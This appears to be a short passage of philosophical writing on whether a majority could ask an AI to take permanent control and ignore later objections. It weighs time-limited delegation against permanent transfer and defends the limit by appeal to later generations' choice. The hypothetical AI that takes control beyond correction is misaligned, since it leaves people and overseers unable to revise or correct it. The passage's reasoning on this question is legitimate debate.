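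People could also use their authority to give it up. Suppose a large majority asks an AI to take control permanently and ignore any later objections. If the AI agrees, nobody can correct it afterwards, but if it refuses, people's right to the final say becomes something they can't revise. A designer might let them hand over control for only a year at a time, so that they could change their minds or renew the arrangement. This would still overrule people who sincerely wanted the transfer to be permanent. The best defence of the limit is that later generations should be able to choose for themselves. That is also a value, though a much less demanding one than a complete ranking of outcomes.
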